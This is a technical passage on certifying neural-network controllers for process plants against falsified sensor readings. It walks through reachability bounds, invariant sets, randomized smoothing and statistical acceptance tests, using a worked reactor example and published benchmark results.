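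The easiest way to get one is to bound the controller and the process separately. Suppose the temperature is within a of the set-point. The reading is then within a + 2, the command is within 0.6(a + 2) or 5, whichever is smaller, and the next temperature is within

a_next = 1.1a + min(5, 0.6(a + 2))

The alternative is to start from the combined formula found earlier, x_next = 0.5x − 0.6d, in which the temperature appears only once. The bound becomes

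a_next = 0.5a + 1.2

Starting from the set-point, the two calculations give very different results:

| Minute | Bound, controller and process separate | Bound, both together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 2 | 3.24 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 3 | 6.7 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 4 | 12.4 °C | 2.25 °C |
| 5 | 18.6 °C | 2.33 °C |
| 6 | 25.5 °C | 2.36 °C |

The separate bound passes the trip limit of 20 °C at minute 6, which is a false alarm. The joint bound approaches 2.4 °C and never exceeds it. It is exact because a reading that is always 2 °C too low produces these temperatures.

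The separate calculation goes wrong because it combines the highest temperature with the strongest heating. At minute 2, it includes a case where the reactor is 3.24 °C too hot but the controller reads it as 5.24 °C too cold and heats it. That reading would be wrong by almost 8.5 °C, but the attacker can change the reading by only 2 °C.

### "Not proved safe" and "unsafe"

The separate calculation is still a valid proof for the first five minutes, but it is inconclusive after that. To show the reactor is unsafe, the engineer would need an actual sequence of errors, each within 2 °C, that takes the temperature past 20 °C, and no such sequence exists. A tool that reports "unknown" has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

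Better tools can settle many of these cases, but not all of them. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. No algorithm can correctly answer every reachability question about such systems, however long it runs.

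Splitting the set can tighten a loose bound. If the engineer cuts the temperature range into pieces of width w and bounds each piece separately, the bound settles at 2.4 + 1.2w. Pieces 1 °C wide give 3.6 °C, and pieces 0.1 °C wide give 2.52 °C, both far below the trip limit. The 1 °C version needs only eight pieces, but eight pieces for each of 41 quantities would make about 10³⁷ combinations.

The other remedy is to keep track of how quantities depend on each other, as the joint calculation does. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine both remedies in a tool called CLIPPER. It first computes a box of states at each step, which is fast but discards the dependence between steps. If these boxes fail the check, it expresses the later states as linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, using the straight-line bounds that verifiers apply to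 single networks. It can also split the set of states partway through a run. On two simulated systems, with the number of pieces fixed at 96, splitting partway made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

The shape of the sets matters too. If the process turns a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the excess builds up as the turning continues, a problem known as the wrapping effect. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses shapes that can tilt, which Akinwande and colleagues think is probably why it beat CLIPPER on vehicles that change heading.

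### A set that the loop cannot leave

Invariance avoids the step-by-step calculation. The engineer proposes a barrier function B, which is zero or negative inside the chosen set and positive outside it, and proves three things:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(f(x, π(x + d))) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0 and every d in D.

The third condition means that no allowed error can take the loop out of the set in one step. The same is true at every later step, so the proof holds for any length of operation. For the reactor, B(x) = |x| − 2.4 meets all three conditions.

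A Lyapunov function V also shows that the loop recovers from a disturbance. V is zero at the set-point and positive everywhere else, and with correct readings it must fall at every step. With false readings it can't always fall, since an attacker can push a reactor away from its set-point. The engineer therefore requires a decrease only outside a small band:

V(f(x, π(x + d))) < V(x) for every d in D and every x with c < V(x) < ρ

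The engineer also proves that the band V(x) ≤ c is invariant. For V(x) = |x| on the reactor, c is 2.4 and ρ is 50, the temperature beyond which full cooling is too weak. A reactor that starts 19 °C above its set-point therefore cools towards the 2.4 °C band however the attacker uses a 2 °C error. The step-by-step proof doesn't cover this case because it starts from the set-point.

For a neural controller, the engineer can give these conditions to a network verifier. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of inputs, while the set V(x) < ρ usually has a curved edge. Requiring V to decrease throughout the surrounding box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists, so they have the verifier prove that, for every x in the box, either x is outside the curved set or V decreases. Their examples have no sensor error, but an engineer can include it by adding d to the verifier's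 inputs, which means 41 more uncertain numbers for 41 sensors.

The failure of a candidate range is not evidence of danger. For the controller with the hidden spike, the band of 2.4 °C fails because one false reading can take the reactor from 2.4 to 7.6 °C. A band of 5 °C also fails, because the next temperature can be 10.5 °C. But the range from −2.4 to 10.5 °C is invariant. The spike can take the reactor no higher than 10.5 °C, and at temperatures beyond the spike's reach the controller cools enough to bring the temperature down. The spiked controller therefore has a permanent certificate as well. Its upper limit cannot be improved, because the planned attack peaks at 10.5 °C.

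Finding a good candidate is the hard part, and researchers often train a second network to serve as V or B. (The section on building controllers covers training for a larger certified region. Engineers also use barrier functions to filter commands in a running plant.)

A reachability calculation can also prove invariance. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller for unlimited time if the states reachable at one step all lie within those reachable at the step before, and no state reached so far is unsafe. A larger starting set can make this proof easier. On the reactor, a calculation that starts exactly at the set-point never meets the first condition, because the bound keeps rising towards 2.4 °C. If it starts from a band of 2.5 °C, the next bound is 2.45 °C and the proof is complete after one step.

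Certificates also differ in the kind of disturbance they cover. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, certify a learned observer, a component that estimates the state of a system and the disturbances acting on it from measurements. They tested it on drone and underwater-vehicle benchmarks with no trip. Their Lyapunov inequality includes a term for the disturbance:

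(change in V without the disturbance) + ρV + 2εM‖Pη‖ ≤ 0

Here η is the estimation error, P is the matrix that defines V = ηᵀPη, ρ is now the required rate of decrease, ε is a tuning constant, and M is the limit on how fast the disturbance can change. The disturbance acts on the process, and the model assumes that measurements are exact, so the certificate does not cover forged readings.

### Working backward from the limit

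In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and Sun (2021) used linear programming to compute forward reachable sets for loops with neural controllers. They argue that working backward, to find which states can lead to a given set, is equally important for safety. For a plant under attack, this means finding the states from which an attacker can force a trip, and how soon.

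An attacker who can replace the reactor's temperature reading with any value can make the controller heat at full power. A reactor at x °C then reaches 1.1x + 5 °C a minute later. Solving for x repeatedly, starting from the 20 °C trip limit, shows that the attacker can force a trip in one minute from above 13.6 °C, in two from above 7.9 °C, in three from above 2.6 °C and in four from above −2.2 °C. If the attacker can shift the reading by at most 2 °C, they cannot force a trip from any temperature below the limit.

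Going backward through a network is harder than going forward. The reactor's controller orders full cooling for every reading above about 8.3 °C, so the reading can't be determined from the command. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that the standard tools only pass sets forward through a network, and that using specially designed invertible networks would greatly restrict the choice of controller. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that combining forward and backward analysis improves performance.

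Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids inverting the network by working backward in time over a grid of states. Let l(x) be the margin to the safety limit. The method calculates the worst margin that an attacker can cause between step t and the final step T:

W_T(x) = l(x)

W_t(x) = min( l(x), the smallest W_{t+1}(f(x, π(x + d))) over all d in D )

If W₀(x) is positive, no allowed sequence of errors can break the limit within T steps from x. In continuous time, these rules become a partial differential equation, and the method is named after that equation.

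Lin and colleagues also applied this method to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, again with no trip. A neural network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steered. The model had three state variables, the proof covered 20 seconds, and each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. They took the error bounds from tests of the network on simulated runway images. With bounds wide enough to include 99.68% of the observed errors, they could prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway. At 99.7%, the aircraft left the runway in the worst case, but it stayed on with different steering gains. About one observed error in 300 was outside the bounds, so the proof depends heavily on how rare such errors are and whether an attacker can cause them.

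In the rover example, the errors could grow by 0.1 m and 0.02 radians for every second the rover drove in the dark. Bounding the network over a five-second horizon took about 30 minutes, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. The result showed how long the rover could safely drive before it had to switch on its lights and correct its position. A plant engineer could similarly ask how long a plant can keep running once a sensor's reading is no longer trusted.

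Random testing of the conventional controller that the rover's network had learned to imitate missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 simulated runs from each state on the grid.

Their comparison with NNV, an established tool that propagates sets, measures how much over-approximation can worsen the results. Both methods had to find every state from which the rover might hit an obstacle, given errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.1 radians.

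| Horizon | States flagged by the Hamilton-Jacobi method | States flagged by NNV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 |

The numbers are volumes, in square metres times radians. A state is safe if any sound method clears it, so at least 68% of the volume NNV flagged at 2.5 seconds was a false alarm. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all its horizons. The Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, but it needs a grid, so it suits only processes with a few state variables.

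### The smallest error that breaks the loop

An engineer can also look for the smallest error that causes a failure. For the original reactor, that error is about 16.7 °C. If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, a tree search can find the smallest error even when the controller is a neural network.

Each node of the tree is a state of the process, and each branch is an action. For each action, a network verifier finds the smallest reading error that would make the controller choose it. The search extends the path whose largest error so far is smallest. The first path to reach an unsafe state is the one that needs the least error, because the search would have extended any path that needed less first. If the engineer stops the search early, the error level reached so far is still a valid lower bound on the error needed to reach an unsafe state.

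Suppose the reactor's controller has three settings: full heating for readings of −2 °C or below, full cooling for 2 °C or above, and off in between. Starting from the set-point, an attacker who wants a trip within four minutes must cause heating at every step. The temperature follows the same path as under a fully forged reading and is 16.6 °C after three minutes, so the last step needs a reading about 18.6 °C too low. With five minutes, the attacker can cause heating for three steps and then keep the controller off for two while the reaction heats itself to just over 20 °C. The largest error needed is then about 16.2 °C. A result for the smallest error that can cause a trip therefore holds only for the time horizon searched.

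Researchers have run this search on four simulated systems with learned controllers and no trips. On a cart balancing a pole, limited to 15 steps, the smallest error that caused a failure was 1.6% of each reading's range. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65% and needed 2.5% to succeed every time, so it came close to the best possible attack. Two simpler attack methods needed more than 13%, and an engineer who tried only those would have overestimated the controller's tolerance about eightfold. For a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the smallest error found across many sampled collisions was 0.63%. On all four systems, every failure required false readings at several steps.

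The guarantee applies to one starting state at a time, and sampling many starting states doesn't extend it to those in between. The tree also grows quickly, since three actions over 20 steps give about 3.5 billion paths. Most valves in a process plant move continuously, so the results may not carry over to them. The false readings that had caused collisions with a simplified aircraft controller brought the aircraft close to each other under the original continuous one, but caused no collisions.

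### How large a loop current tools can prove

The best public comparison of tools is an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The benchmarks are all mathematical models, and none includes a trip. The controllers receive the true state, so the sensor perturbation is zero. Most of the uncertainty is in the starting state.

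| Closed loop | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | Three tools proved it, in 0.6 to 4.1 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | Two tools proved it, in 67 s and 14 min |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 min |
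| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | One tool proved it in 4 min, after cutting the starting ranges to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | No tool proved it |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. Spacecraft docking has only four, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the cart-pole hard, because each step adds over-approximation. Finding failures can be much quicker than proving safety. For a 12-variable airplane model whose controller breaks its limits, three tools found a violation in two to seven seconds.

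Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. One tool, JuliaReach, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools solved essentially the same benchmarks as the year before.

CLIPPER was not among the 2026 entrants, but Akinwande and colleagues tested it on versions of the 2025 benchmarks that advance in fixed time steps. It certified cruise control in 0.5 seconds, compared with 12 and 111 seconds for two older tools that use mixed-integer programming. It took 79 seconds on a simple car model, while the older tools took about 1 hour and 4.5 hours. None of the tools they tried solved the fixed-step quadrotor or spacecraft benchmarks. In these models too, the disturbances affect the process but not the sensors.

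The Tennessee Eastman process is much larger than any of these, with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. Controllers in the competition have at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs. A proof would also need to cover many more control steps. In Tuptuk and Hailes's simulations, the forged feed-flow reading took at least 31 minutes to shut the plant down, which is about 1,900 steps at one reading a second, while the longest competition benchmark has 500. A proof against false readings would also have to allow for a new error in each attacked measurement at every step.

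None of the competition's benchmarks comes from a process plant, and no one seems to have published a proof of this kind for a neural controller running the whole Tennessee Eastman process. A proof for a single vessel with a few readings is more realistic, particularly if the engineer can find an invariant set and so avoid computing thousands of steps.

### What each proof assumes

A closed-loop proof depends on a model of the process, a bound on the errors, a set of starting states and a horizon. The combinations vary widely:

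| Proof | Process model | Sensor error | Starting states | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, separate bounds | Growth factor 1.1 | Up to 2 °C | Set-point only | 5 minutes |
| Reactor, invariant set | Growth factor 1.1 | Up to 2 °C | Within 2.4 °C | Unlimited |
| Aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | Three equations, constant speed | 99.68% of errors seen in tests | One position | 20 seconds |
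| Rover (Lin and colleagues) | Three equations, constant speed | Growing to 0.5 m and 0.1 radians | All states the method did not flag | 5 seconds |
| Cruise control (Sasaki and colleagues) | Six equations for two cars | None | A range of positions and speeds | 5 seconds |

A small change to the model can reverse the result. In the pendulum benchmark, the pendulum must stay within a certain range of angles during the second half of a one-second run. Three tools proved that it does when the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in a simulation of that version the pendulum left the range. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the pendulum's continuous motion with straight-line steps, and their version also failed the requirement. The controller's trained parameters and the range of starting positions were the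 same in all of these versions.

The reactor's growth factor matters even more. Suppose a more concentrated feed makes the reaction release more heat, so that a deviation grows by 70% a minute instead of 10%. The loop becomes

x_next = 1.7x − 0.6(x + d) = 1.1x − 0.6d

Any deviation now grows by 10% a minute even when the readings are correct. If the reading is always 2 °C too low, the temperature passes the supposed limit of 2.4 °C at step 2, the trip limit at step 10 and the hazard limit at step 11. The algebra behind the 2.4 °C bound is still right, but it assumes that the reactor's growth factor is 1.1, which is no longer true.

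Smaller changes also weaken the bound:

| True growth factor | Largest deviation with a 2 °C error |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.4 °C |
| 1.2 | 3 °C |
| 1.3 | 4 °C |
| 1.4 | 6 °C |
| 1.5 | No limit |

At 1.5, the formula without stops would give 12 °C. But full cooling can hold this reactor only up to 10 °C, so the temperature runs away before it reaches 12 °C.

An engineer who is unsure of the growth factor can include the uncertainty in the proof. If the factor can take any value from 1.0 to 1.2 and can change from minute to minute, the bound becomes a_next = 0.6a + 1.2, which settles at 3 °C. This reduces the margin by only 0.6 °C. The engineer then needs plant data showing that the factor stays in that range as the feed changes and the cooling surfaces foul.

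## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The proofs described so far require the network's trained weights, and the closed-loop proofs also require equations for the process. An engineer may have neither, for example when a supplier delivers the controller as a sealed program. Statistical methods only require running the controller many times. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability and depends on where the readings come from.

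### Averaging over deliberate noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a network's input on purpose, evaluates the network on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then no perturbation with a Euclidean size below R can change the winner:

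R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It works because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy readings slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the most probable answer stays the same, whatever the network outputs at individual points.

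The reactor controller with the hidden spike orders full heating when the reading is exactly 3 °C above the set-point. Suppose the engineer adds noise with σ = 2 °C to this reading many times and takes the controller's majority decision over the noisy copies. The controller orders heating for the roughly 6.7% of copies that fall below the set-point and for another 0.3% that land on the spike. It orders cooling for the remaining 93.0%, so the majority decision is cooling and R is 2 × 1.48 = 2.96 °C. Without the spike, the formula gives exactly 3 °C, the distance to the set-point, where the correct decision changes.

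In practice, the engineer has to estimate p_A. If the controller chooses heating for 70 of 1,000 noisy copies, the true share for cooling is at least 91.5% with 95% confidence, and the certified radius falls to about 2.7 °C.

The formula assumes nothing about the network's structure or size. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Deterministic verifiers have since handled some networks of that size, but only for certain questions. Heavier smoothing lowers accuracy, though. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of unaltered photographs with σ = 0.25, but on only 44% with σ = 1.

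### Certifying each action

In 2021, two groups extended smoothing to controllers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified one action at a time, for controllers that score each action on a short list and take the best. They average each score over noisy readings and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The action then stays the same for any perturbation smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(best score) − Φ⁻¹(second-best score)]

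If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 and σ is 2 °C, r is about 0.59 °C. A larger σ increases r if the scores stay the same, but more noise also brings the average scores closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task. In simulations with learned controllers and no trip, the game Freeway tolerated noise of 1.0, while Pong needed about 0.01 to 0.03.

A valve can take any position, so the engineer would average the command itself. Wu and colleagues prove that this average changes by at most √(2/π) × (range of the output)/σ per unit of perturbation. On the reactor, where commands run from −5 to 5, that limit is 4 units per degree, compared with 680 on the spike without averaging. After averaging, the spike adds only about 0.014 to the command.

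Like the earlier bounds on single commands, a per-step certificate does not show that the action is safe. If the perturbation exceeds the radius at even one step, the certificates no longer determine the rest of the run. Wu and colleagues address this by searching every sequence of actions the attacker could cause. The search requires a deterministic process and grows quickly with the length of the run.

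### Certifying a whole run

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of a run and let individual actions change. The controller adds fresh noise to each reading before using it. Suppose a run without an attack succeeds with probability at least p, where "success" can be any yes-or-no result, such as staying below the trip limit. Under an attack, the probability of success is still at least

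Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the attacker's budget for the whole run, calculated by squaring every error at every step, adding the squares and taking the square root.

The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far, including the noise already added. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for this bound, no such attacker does more damage than one who uses the whole budget on the first reading. They show that the bound is tight by constructing a process and a controller that reach it. The theorem requires no equations for the process and no access to the network, and it applies to continuous commands.

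In simulations of Pong and of a cart balancing a pole, again with no trip, the certified scores of smoothed controllers were higher than the scores of unprotected controllers under an actual attack. This is a strong result, but the runs were short, with one round of Pong taking about 100 steps.

### Why a long run exhausts the budget

Consider an eight-hour shift on the reactor, which is 480 one-minute steps. A steady bias of 2 °C has a Euclidean size of

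2 × √480 ≈ 43.8 °C

Suppose the engineer adds noise with σ = 2 °C and simulates 10,000 shifts, none of which reaches the trip limit. With 95% confidence, p is at least 0.9997. To guarantee that at least 99% of shifts avoid a trip under attack, B can be at most about 2.2 °C. The longer the run, the smaller the steady bias this budget covers:

| Length of run | Largest steady bias covered |
|---|---|
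| 1 minute | 2.2 °C |
| 10 minutes | 0.70 °C |
| 60 minutes | 0.29 °C |
| 480 minutes | 0.10 °C |

The invariant set found earlier covers errors of 2 °C every minute, for ever, without any added noise.

More simulations would not close this gap, because no useful certificate for a budget of 43.8 °C can exist. It would also have to cover attacks that concentrate the errors. For example, four readings that are too low by 8.3, 13.3, 18.8 and 24.9 °C make the original controller heat at full power and trip the reactor in four minutes. The Euclidean size of these errors is 34.9 °C. Adding 4 °C to each error to overcome the noise raises it to 42.5 °C, which is still within the budget.

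Wu and colleagues' bounds on total reward have the same problem, because a limit of ε on the error at each step enters their formulas as ε√H over H steps. If rewards run from 0 to 1, their lower bound on the average reward for this shift is below zero unless σ exceeds 35 °C. Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in Pong, where their certificates were useful for a single round but not for a full game, which ends when one player reaches 21 goals.

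### A high average reward can hide trips

Researchers often certify the average total reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimization to calculate a lower bound on it directly, whereas the earlier method first estimated the whole distribution of rewards. But an average is not a safety limit, because very different trip rates can produce the same average. Suppose the reactor earns one point for every minute before a trip, up to 480 per shift. An average of 475 could mean that the reactor trips immediately in one shift out of 96 and never in the others, or that it trips after 475 minutes in every shift.

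The engineer can avoid this by certifying the yes-or-no event "no trip during the shift", but the required probability is high. With three shifts a day, a 99% guarantee per shift allows about 11 trips a year, while the low-demand range for an SIS assumes at most one.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalizes bad runs more heavily:

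U = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × total reward)), with β negative

For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. It is closer to a safety statement because a certified U also limits the chance of a reward of r or less to exp(β(U − r)). The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues proved this simplification valid for their own bound, but here it is only assumed, so the engineer needs a further argument before applying the result to an attack that lasts a whole shift.

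None of their simulations include trips. One simulates the decision of when to repair a deteriorating machine. Controllers trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, because they repaired the machine earlier and a wrong reading was less likely to change their decision. Too much caution lowered the bounds again, because the controller repaired the machine too often.

### What the added noise costs

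Even without an attack, noise with σ = 2 °C makes the reactor's temperature vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 °C and keeps the cooling equipment moving every minute. Averaging many noisy copies avoids most of this movement, but the network must still give good answers on noisy readings.

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, measured how much randomized smoothing reduces the success rate of a learned controller steering four simulated robots across a grid. The simulation had no safety trip. Without protection, 95.8% of robots reached their goals when there was no attack, but only 2.5% did under the strongest attack. Smoothing reduced success without an attack to about 65%. Ahmed therefore trained the controller on altered readings, with a penalty for actions that change easily under noise, and deployed it without smoothing. With this controller,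 95.0% of robots reached their goals without an attack and 77.5% did under the worst one.

The smoothing certificate describes a controller that adds noise, so it doesn't apply to this deployed controller. A large certified radius was also a poor guide to performance. The version with the largest average radius succeeded in only 57.5% of cases without an attack and 0.8% under the worst attack.

### Testing with sampled demands

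Engineers can also estimate a failure rate by sampling, without adding noise to the controller. In statistical model checking, they run the system many times, test each run against a formula such as "the temperature never exceeds 20", and use the results to bound the probability that a future run violates it. The same calculation applies to a learned trip or detector, with each demand counted as one test.

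Suppose the component fails on a share p of demands. The chance that n independent demands reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true share is no higher than p, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| PFD to demonstrate | Upper limit of | Demands needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

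A single failure raises the first figure to 473. The demands must also be independent, so 2,995 repetitions of one test fire in one position are little better than a single test. (How assessors judge a SIL claim comes in a later section.)

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a learned component's wrong decisions should count toward the limit on dangerous random failures, which also covers the hardware. If a safety function may have a PFD of 0.005 and its hardware accounts for 0.004, only 0.001 remains for the network. The test then needs 2,995 demands instead of 598. For evidence from past operation, they give minimums of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say that such totals are hard to reach. A fleet of 1,000 units would need about four months to reach the SIL 1 minimum and 34 years to reach the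 SIL 4 minimum.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of sampling into an acceptance test for sealed controllers. The researchers ran simulated robots with learned controllers and no trip, 10,000 times per setting, and counted a run as a failure if the robot missed its goal or exceeded its safety allowance. A controller passed if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. One car controller failed in 4.60% of runs but was rejected because its bound was 5.10%. Another controller, which steered a robot to a target, failed in 2.87% of runs without noise. Adding noise scaled to a tenth of each quantity's range raised its failure rate to only 2.96% when the noise affected just the actions, but to 68% when it also affected the readings.

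Two related methods bound a quantity instead of a failure rate. In the simplest scenario bound, an engineer simulates 299 shifts and records the highest temperature. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of future shifts will exceed that temperature. A conformal bound needs only 99 shifts to show that the next one has at most a 1% chance of exceeding their highest temperature. It needs fewer because its 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 shifts the engineer might have drawn, so it gives less assurance about the set actually drawn.

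The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of sensors. An engineer could therefore test a neural controller on the whole Tennessee Eastman simulator, which is far larger than the systems covered by published closed-loop proofs. Errors in the simulator would carry over to the bound, but testing on the plant itself is slow, since 10,000 eight-hour shifts take about nine years. Where a deterministic condition is available, it can replace sampling. Earlier work used a sampling bound to check networks that imitate model predictive control. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives a certificate that doesn't need this test.

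### When an attacker chooses the demand

All these sampling bounds assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Ordinary changes can break this assumption. GS and colleagues restart the simulator with new random conditions before every run, but consecutive shifts in a plant share the same fouled pipes and feedstock. An attacker breaks the assumption deliberately by looking for cases that random tests are least likely to include.

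Suppose a learned flame detector misses one infrared pattern that occurs in one real fire out of 100,000. It has a 74% chance of passing the test with 29,956 fires, and the resulting claim of a PFD below 0.0001 is true for ordinary fires. But an attacker who can reproduce the pattern causes a miss every time. If just one demand in 1,000 is such an attack, the overall PFD is

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.00101

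This is about 100 times the figure for ordinary fires. More random testing would measure only the first term more precisely.

Testing under a simulated attack helps, but the resulting bound applies only to that attack. GS and colleagues include a simulated attack that makes bounded changes to readings and actions. A different attack could do much more damage, as the earlier comparison of attacks on a simulated robot showed.

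Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because the controller adds noise after the attacker has altered the reading, so the attacker can no longer choose the exact number that reaches the network. With σ = 2 °C, an attacker aiming for the spike would hit it at most 0.4% of the time. This holds even if the attacker knows all the earlier noise, as long as they cannot predict the next value. The controller must therefore generate the noise internally, out of the attacker's reach, from a source the attacker cannot reproduce.

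## Building a controller that can be certified

Verifiers often cannot prove the safety of a network that was trained without verification in mind. An engineer who controls the training can make a proof more likely in four ways: by training on harmful readings, training the controller together with its certificate, copying a conventional controller that tolerates copying errors, or repairing the finished controller. The experiments behind all four methods are simulations with a learned controller and no safety trip.

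### Training on harmful readings

Adversarial training runs an attack during training. For each example, a gradient search looks for the allowed error d that does the most harm L, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm:

minimise over the weights: average over x of ( largest L(x, d) over all d in D )

The choice of L matters as much here as it does for an attacker. Suppose the only adjustable number in the small reactor's controller is its gain k, and readings can be wrong by up to 2 °C. If L is the change in the command, training pushes the gain towards zero, and the reactor runs away. If L is instead the largest deviation in temperature, which is 2k/(k − 0.1) for gains between 0.1 and 1.1, training raises the gain from 0.6 to 1.1 and the largest deviation falls from 2.4 to 2.2 °C.

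Adversarial training can greatly improve test results, and it was part of the training that made Ahmed's simulated robots far more resistant to attack. But it cannot by itself prove a controller robust, because the search can miss the worst case. On the reactor controller, 1,000 random starts would almost certainly find the spike, and training could then flatten it. If the spike were a hundred times narrower, 1,000 starts would miss it 95% of the time, and training would leave it in place.

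### Training the controller together with its certificate

A Lyapunov function V must fall at every step until the process is close to its set-point. An engineer can represent V by a second network and train both networks at once to reduce

average over stored states of max(0, V(x_next) − V(x) + margin)

A gradient search then looks for states where V rises. Training continues with these counterexamples added to the stored states, and a verifier checks the final result. On the spiked controller with V(x) = |x|, the search might find x = 3, where full heating takes the reactor to 8.3 °C and V rises by 5.3. Further training would lower the spike.

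Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) write in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that training often fails when both networks start from random weights. A random controller tends to make the loop unstable, and then no V can decrease. They first train the controller to copy a linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller designed for a linear approximation of the process. They then train V for that controller, and finally train the two together. They also build V to be positive everywhere except at the set-point, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. For a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, they leave a small zone around the set-point unverified because the decrease there is too close to zero for the solver.

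These proofs usually assume that the controller receives the full state. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. Their pendulum controller receives only the angle, and a learned observer estimates the rest of the state. They trained the controller, observer and V together, and the certificate covers both the true state and the error in the estimate, so an initial estimation error shrinks toward zero. But the proof allows uncertainty only in the starting conditions and treats every later reading as exact, so it does not cover an attacker who keeps falsifying the angle.

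In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that training on counterexamples can also leave a network whose bounds are so loose that verification takes hours, even when the search finds no more counterexamples. They train on the bounds instead. Their method divides the states into boxes, computes an upper limit on the violation in each box, and adjusts the weights to lower it. After each pass through the data, it splits the boxes it could not verify. The verifier later starts from these boxes instead of from scratch.

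They compared the method with Yang and colleagues' on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane:

| Controller receives | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Partial measurements | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) presents a later method that handles continuous-time processes and enlarges the training region during training. Many earlier methods fixed this region in advance.

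Large growth factors need some care, because they depend on the baseline. Junnarkar and colleagues certified a region 78 times as large as the one from the older quadratic-inequality technique, known as the linear matrix inequality method. Their pendulum results separate the causes:

| What changed | Certified area | Compared with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (older method) | 0.16 | 1 |
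| Verifier only | 8.2 | 51 times |
| Verifier, and training of the certificate | 10.8 | 67.5 times |
| Verifier, and training of certificate and controller | 12.5 | 78 times |

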